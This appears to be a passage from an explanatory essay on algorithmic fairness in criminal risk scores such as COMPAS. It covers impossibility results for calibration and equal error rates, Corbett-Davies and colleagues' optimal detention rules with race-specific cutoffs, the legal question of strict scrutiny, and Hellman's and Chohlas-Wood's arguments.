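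Her remaining option is to equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ, which she says may be preferable in some cases. One can do this with a different score or with a separate cutoff for each group. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants in the table, 70% of the Black defendants labelled high risk would reoffend, compared with 59% of the white defendants given that label. Under her penalty model, the average penalty would then be the same for both groups among people who reoffend, and likewise among those who do not. The case for this option is good where the label triggers a fixed penalty, but weaker where a judge reads the label as evidence, because it would understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

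In the first version of the paper, Chouldechova warned that equal overall error rates can hide gaps among people with similar prior records, so someone has to decide which groups to compare.

### The same conflict in educational testing

Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) describes disagreement among researchers over how to check tests for bias, although Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS partly by arguing that test designers had settled the question long ago. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to ask whether tests for college and employment were fair to Black candidates. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts too high or too low a result for one group, which resembles a calibration check. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this ignores the different error rates that arise when base rates differ. He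 wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group.

In the same year, Richard Darlington proved that the two standards conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or success is uncorrelated with group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Darlington also noted that Thorndike's standard lies midway between two others, and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". By 1976, researchers had also described predictive parity and error rate balance under other names. They never agreed on which standard to use, and work on the question largely stopped.

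### How much a small tolerance changes

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that models which nearly meet all the criteria are "abundant rather than rare". To show this, they rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV in two groups that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. They repeated the count for eleven base rates in each group, from 1% to 99%, and varied how far apart the two groups' rates could be.

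| Largest difference allowed in each rate | Solutions for all pairs of base rates | Solutions for base rates of 40% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,640 | 0 |
| 2 points | 9,964 | 106 |
| 5 points | 36,796 | 1,116 |
| 10 points | 199,314 | 8,264 |

With no tolerance, every solution had equal base rates, as the theorems require. The rest of the table is also consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem. That theorem no longer constrains a 12-point gap in base rates once the slack exceeds about 1.2%, and Bell and colleagues allow far more slack than that.

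The counts are less encouraging than they look, because each solution is a set of rates, not a working model, and a model with some of these rates would be useless. Of the 1,116 solutions for base rates of 40% and 50% with a 5-point tolerance, at least 495 have PPVs below 50% in both groups. In the group where half the people have the outcome, a positive label from such a model would be right less often than one assigned at random.

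Under the identity, a label could keep all three measures within 5 points across the two groups, even with Broward's base rates. For example, it could have PPVs of 65% and 60%, false positive rates of 20% and 15%, and false negative rates of 64% and 65%. But this label would miss almost two thirds of the people who reoffend. If it missed 40% of them in each group, the same PPVs would give false positive rates of 34% and 26%, an 8-point gap that exceeds the tolerance.

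Bell and colleagues also find that the criteria are easier to meet when the PPV is high, and that labeling fewer people tends to raise it. The identity explains part of this. With a PPV of 90% and a label applied to only 20% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in Broward would be 2.3% and 1.4%. These differ by less than a percentage point, but one is still 1.6 times the other, so whether they count as nearly equal depends on whether they are compared by difference or by ratio.

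On real data, Bell and colleagues compared groups' error rates by ratio instead of difference, because two small rates can differ by little even when one is several times the other. They used five datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine, students in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census records from New York. For each outcome, they searched for a list of people to label positive, of whom at most 70% could really have the outcome. Each group's FPR, FNR and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. In 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and grouping, they could meet every requirement without lowering the PPV for at least one list length. In one case with base rates close to Broward's, an income measure with rates of 36% for women and 47% for men, this was possible at every list length they tried.

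But the search used the true outcomes to choose who went on the list, so it shows only that a suitable list exists, not that anyone could find it from what they know beforehand. The same information would also be enough to compile a perfect list. The tolerance is also generous. With Broward's base rates, a label with exactly equal error rates could have PPVs of 72% and 61%, a ratio of 1.18, and still be within the tolerance. Someone who thinks a high-risk label should mean the same thing for everyone would probably not accept that.

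A stricter test is to adjust a trained model's scores and try them on new people. A year earlier, Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues did this in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* by randomly moving some people into nearby score bins, with different probabilities for each group. They wanted the groups to have similar score distributions overall, similar score distributions among people with the same outcome, and similar outcome rates at each score. In one test on new data, the largest gap in score distributions among people with the same outcome fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points, and the scores ranked people almost as well as before. The largest gap in outcome rates at the same score stayed at about 15 points, so the difficulty showed up in practice as well as in theory. Hsu and colleagues write that the theoretical limits "remain undisputed".

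More recently, Matsui Smola and Smola set predictive parity aside and calculated how much inequality is unavoidable when the goal is equal error rates and equal shares of each group labeled high-risk. The gap in those shares plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the label's predictive signal. The signal is the difference between the rates at which people who reoffend and people who don't are labeled high-risk. For white defendants in ProPublica's table it is 29 points, so the minimum total is about 3.5 points, while the actual total for COMPAS is 45. Unequal base rates therefore don't make most of the disparity in COMPAS labels unavoidable, and a label with a similar signal could avoid much of it by giving up equal predictive value.

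## What equal error rates cost when one cutoff is replaced by two

A court can make error rates equal if it gives up equal predictive value, and the obvious way to do so is to set a separate cutoff for each race. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) explained to *Washington Post* readers why the two sides' standards conflict. In a 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, joined by the law professor Aziz Huq, relied on Kleinberg and colleagues for that conflict and proved which rule for detaining defendants is best and how it changes when it must also meet one of the usual definitions of fairness.

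### Why the disparity had to run in one direction

The *Post* article uses ProPublica's data on about 5,000 defendants. Black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate within the low-risk category, and also within the medium and high categories combined. Overall, though, Black defendants reoffended more often, at 52% against 39%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that it follows that Black defendants will be labeled higher risk more often than white defendants (58% against 33% in these data), including among those who do not reoffend (42% against 22%).

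A group's base rate is the average of the reoffending rates in its two risk categories, weighted by how many people are in each. If each category has the same reoffending rate in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have a larger share of its members in the high-risk category. Some of those extra people will not reoffend, which raises the group's false positive rate. In the example below, each group has 100 people, and 60% of those labelled high risk and 30% of those labelled low risk reoffend.

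| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 70, of whom 42 reoffend | 30, of whom 18 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 30, of whom 9 reoffend | 70, of whom 21 reoffend |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 57% (28 of 49) | 20% (12 of 61) |
| False negative rate | 18% (9 of 51) | 54% (21 of 39) |

Chouldechova's identity assumes only that the high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, so the imbalance can fall on either kind of error. If the low-risk label must also be equally reliable, the base rates and the reoffending rates for the two labels determine every entry in the table, and therefore the size of the gap. More informative labels shrink the gap. If 80% of the high-risk and 20% of the low-risk people reoffended, the false positive rates would be 21% and 10%. The gap disappears only if everyone labelled high risk reoffends.

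COMPAS's risk labels were only roughly equally predictive for Black and white defendants, which made the gap in false positive rates smaller. In ProPublica's table, 62% of all defendants labelled high risk and 32% of those labelled low risk reoffended. If both races had matched those figures exactly, with each race's base rate unchanged, the false positive rates would have been 51% for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants, instead of 45% and 23%.

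### The best rule for detaining people

The 2017 paper moves from scores to decisions. A decision rule gives each defendant a probability of detention, d(X), based on what the court knows about them, X. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that Y is 1 given X. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define the immediate utility of a rule as

u(d, c) = E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)] = E[d(X)(p − c)]

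where E stands for the average over all defendants. The first term measures the violent crime that detention prevents. The second is the cost of detention, with c, a number between 0 and 1, as the cost of detaining one person in units of crime prevented. If c is 0.25, for example, detaining four people costs as much as one violent crime.

Their main theorem, Theorem 3.2, describes the rule with the highest utility under different requirements:

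- With no fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race.
- If the rule must detain the same share of each group ("statistical parity"), the best rule has a separate cutoff for each group.
- If the false positive rates must be equal ("predictive equality"), the best rule again has a separate cutoff for each group, though at different values.
- If detention rates must be equal among people who share some "legitimate" factor, such as the number of prior convictions, the cutoff depends on both the group and that factor.

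The theorem assumes that risk is spread from 0 to 1 without gaps or clumps. The separate cutoffs could be equal, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

The result for equal detention rates follows because the way to prevent the most crime while detaining 30% of a group is to detain its riskiest 30%. For equal false positive rates, suppose a rule meets the requirement but detains 100 people with a 10% risk of committing a violent crime while releasing many people from the same group with a 50% risk. The court could release those 100, 90 of whom would not offend, and detain 180 of the riskier people, 90 of whom would not offend either. The false positive rate stays the same, but the rule now detains 90 people who would offend instead of 10. Total detentions also rise by only 80, so utility increases. Such swaps remain possible until the rule detains everyone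 in the group above some cutoff and nobody below it. Each swap takes place within one group, so the two groups' cutoffs need not match.

The fairness requirement lowers utility here partly by definition. Adding a requirement to a maximisation problem can never raise the maximum, so any requirement that changes the best decisions must lower utility. The theorem's main contribution is to show that the loss comes from applying different cutoffs to different racial groups. With cutoffs of 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, a court would release a Black defendant with a 15% risk and detain a white defendant with the same risk.

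### The price in Broward County

To estimate the downside of equalizing error rates with two cutoffs, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used 3,377 of ProPublica's defendants and counted arrests for violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model on every available feature except race. It ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data, using 70% of the defendants to choose cutoffs and the rest to measure the results.

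| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under the single cutoff, however, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among people with no violent arrest in the following two years, the rates were 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. Black defendants more often had prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending, so a larger share of them scored above any given cutoff.

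The increases in crime are relative, and the absolute numbers are probably small. About 12% of defendants in ProPublica's violent-crime counts reoffended. At that rate, 120 of every 1,000 defendants would reoffend violently, and a 7% increase among those released would mean at most eight more over two years. In exchange, an 18-point gap in false positive rates would close. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile, but the increase is less dramatic than "7% more violent crime" sounds.

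The estimate also has weaknesses. Pretrial detention prevents only crimes that would have happened before trial, so a two-year count overstates its benefit. And the sample includes only people who spent two years free without a violent arrest or who had one within two years. As described, that rule keeps people with a short follow-up only if they reoffended, the same imbalance that Barenstein found in ProPublica's file.

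### Unequal errors with equal base rates

The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved disappears when base rates are equal, but the tension in the 2017 paper between a single cutoff and equal error rates usually remains. Error rates under a single cutoff depend on how risk is spread within each group, not just on its average. Suppose half of one group has a 10% risk and half has a 30% risk, while in another group 80% of people have a 15% risk and 20% have a 40% risk. Both base rates are 20%, but a cutoff of 25% detains half of the first group and a fifth of the second, with false positive rates of 44% and 15%.

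Economists call this problem infra-marginality. It arises in studies of discrimination when they try to infer the cutoffs that people such as police officers apply. A different cutoff for each race would be direct evidence of unequal treatment. But error rates also depend on people far from the cutoff, so they can differ when the cutoff is the same. ProPublica's figures alone therefore can't show that anyone held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

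### How a calibrated score can discriminate

Calibration does not rule out discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant while appearing neutral. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests and other information to separate Black defendants with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The score is calibrated, since 20% of the people with a score of 20% reoffend in either race. Yet the official detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white defendants.

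The trick resembles redlining, in which lenders judged people by their neighbourhood and ignored evidence that individual minority applicants were creditworthy. The imaginary official also discards information, but about the group he favours. Which group benefits depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 15%, the official would use the same score to detain every white defendant.

Error rates would at least raise suspicion here. If 40% of Black defendants had a risk of 10%, another 40% had a risk of 20% and the remaining 20% had a risk of 40%, their false positive rate would be 15%, against zero for white defendants. But the scores and outcomes alone could not confirm the suspicion, because white defendants might really be harder to tell apart. Someone would have to inspect how the score works and what information it leaves out, which Northpointe prevents by refusing to publish its formula.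 Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had deliberately ignored relevant information. They note, however, that carelessness could have a similar effect and that their own model improved on COMPAS.

A score can also be calibrated to the wrong outcome. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. When checked against data that included blood tests, the model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it took race into account. A recidivism score based on arrest records may misestimate risk in a similar way.

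### The case for one cutoff

Both works lean towards Northpointe without endorsing COMPAS. In the *Post*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that it is "hard to call a rule equitable" if a score of seven means something different for Black and white defendants. They also wrote that people should not dismiss ProPublica's findings as unfortunate but inevitable. They saw an obligation to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, because the errors fall more heavily on Black defendants.

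The 2017 paper is a little more guarded, calling it "ultimately unclear" which course is best in any given situation. It offers three ways to reduce the harm while keeping a single cutoff: collect better data to reduce errors, raise the cutoff so that courts detain fewer people of every race, or replace jail with something less harmful, such as community supervision. The last two don't require anyone to settle which definition of fairness is right. But all three reduce the harm from errors without necessarily making it equal between groups. ProPublica's own figures showed that a higher cutoff can increase the ratio between the groups' false positive rates.

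Corbett-Davies and colleagues also acknowledge that immediate utility leaves a lot out. It treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, though jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children. Relaxing these two assumptions would not change the theorem much, but immediate utility also omits long-term effects. In lending, for example, favouring minority applicants might eventually produce a better distribution of wealth. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how decisions affect people's welfare within and across groups. This criticism is partly justified here, because immediate utility adds up crime and detention without regard to who bears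 them.

### Whether the law allows two cutoffs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also argue that race-specific cutoffs, unlike a single cutoff, would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The government would have to show that a compelling interest justified treating people differently by race.

The paper cites *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a race-conscious admissions plan and upheld it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court applied the same test and ruled against the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The later ruling strengthens the case against race-specific cutoffs, because racial classifications still trigger strict scrutiny and are now harder to defend. It also weakens the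 paper's side remark that a university might reasonably depart from a single cutoff to admit a diverse class, since most universities can no longer do so by giving weight to an applicant's race as such.

The legal argument does little to show whether two cutoffs would be fair, and it applies only to explicit racial classifications, not to every attempt to reduce unequal errors. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) agrees that courts would probably strike down race-specific cutoffs, but argues that they may allow a model to use race to set the weight it gives other facts. For example, if unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, the model could count it only for white defendants.

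Hellman bases this on two kinds of racial classification that lower courts have accepted without strict scrutiny: census questions about race, and police searches based on a witness's description of a suspect. The census affects people only indirectly, and the police rely on a generalisation about witnesses, not about a race. Hellman thinks using race inside a model shares both features. The census analogy seems strained, because a defendant's race would directly change that defendant's score. Hellman acknowledges that the Supreme Court had not ruled on either practice. Its 2023 decision concerned admissions and doesn't settle the question, but the Court's objection to using race as a stereotype gives opponents another argument.

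The gain in Broward might have been small anyway, since Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model ranked defendants no better when they added race. The case for including race is stronger in the diabetes data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that, with a model that ignores race, nearly 14% of all Asian patients would miss a screening from which they could expect to benefit, and about 9% of all white patients would be screened even though the expected costs to them outweigh the benefits.

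### Hellman's defence of error rates

Hellman's larger argument builds on the distinction between what to believe about a defendant and what to do. Equal predictive value helps with the first, but the second also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful award of damages.

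Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate for each group. In ProPublica's table, it is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. If juries could convict Black defendants on weaker evidence than they needed for white defendants, everyone would recognise unequal treatment, and Hellman argues that different error ratios can amount to the same thing.

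But Hellman concedes that they often don't. If the evidence suggests that more people in one group are dangerous, the same standard of evidence will produce more false positives in that group. The theorem makes this precise. A single cutoff of 25% treats failing to detain a violent offender as three times as bad as detaining a harmless person, whatever the defendant's race. Separate cutoffs would weigh the two errors differently for each race, so Hellman's principle that courts should weigh errors equally actually supports a single cutoff.

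A more modest and more convincing claim is that unequal error ratios are a reason to investigate. They may be a sign that policing has distorted the records, or that a score compounds an earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, and a score counts little schooling as a sign of risk, the court uses one injustice to justify another. A single cutoff doesn't prevent this, even if every risk estimate is accurate.

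In later solo work, Huq proposed judging a policy by whether it does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including potential victims of crime, who are often of the same race as the offender. Hellman replies that a benefit to other Black people does not make up for unfairness to the Black people whom the tool scores. She compares the tool to an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Less-prepared men who never sat the exam might then find jobs more easily, but the exam would still be unfair to the men who took it. Her argument seems right about fairness, though it leaves open whether preventing enough violence could justify an unfair tool.

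### When the decision helps the person

Corbett-Davies and Goel again criticized equal error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). In later work, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues argue that equalizing error rates can leave every group worse off. Their example is screening for diabetes, which they assume is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. With that cutoff, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Cutoffs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both miss rates to 0.7%, but they would also screen white patients for whom it isn't worthwhile and turn away Asian patients for whom it is.

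The example is persuasive for screening, where the best decision for the patient is also the best decision overall. It applies less well to jail decisions, because a Black defendant who is released because of a higher cutoff clearly benefits, even if the public faces more risk. Equal error rates would therefore not harm everyone in the group they are meant to help.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues are also more open to trade-offs when money is short. They simulated a city with $10,000 for rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the court, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible would give Black residents about 30% of the rides and produce 730 additional court appearances. Giving them half the rides would produce 710. When the researchers put a choice of this kind to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the most efficient option. The survey was small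 and concerned free rides, so it doesn't show how much additional violent crime people would accept for equal error rates in detention. But it suggests that many people don't want public policy to maximise a single total.
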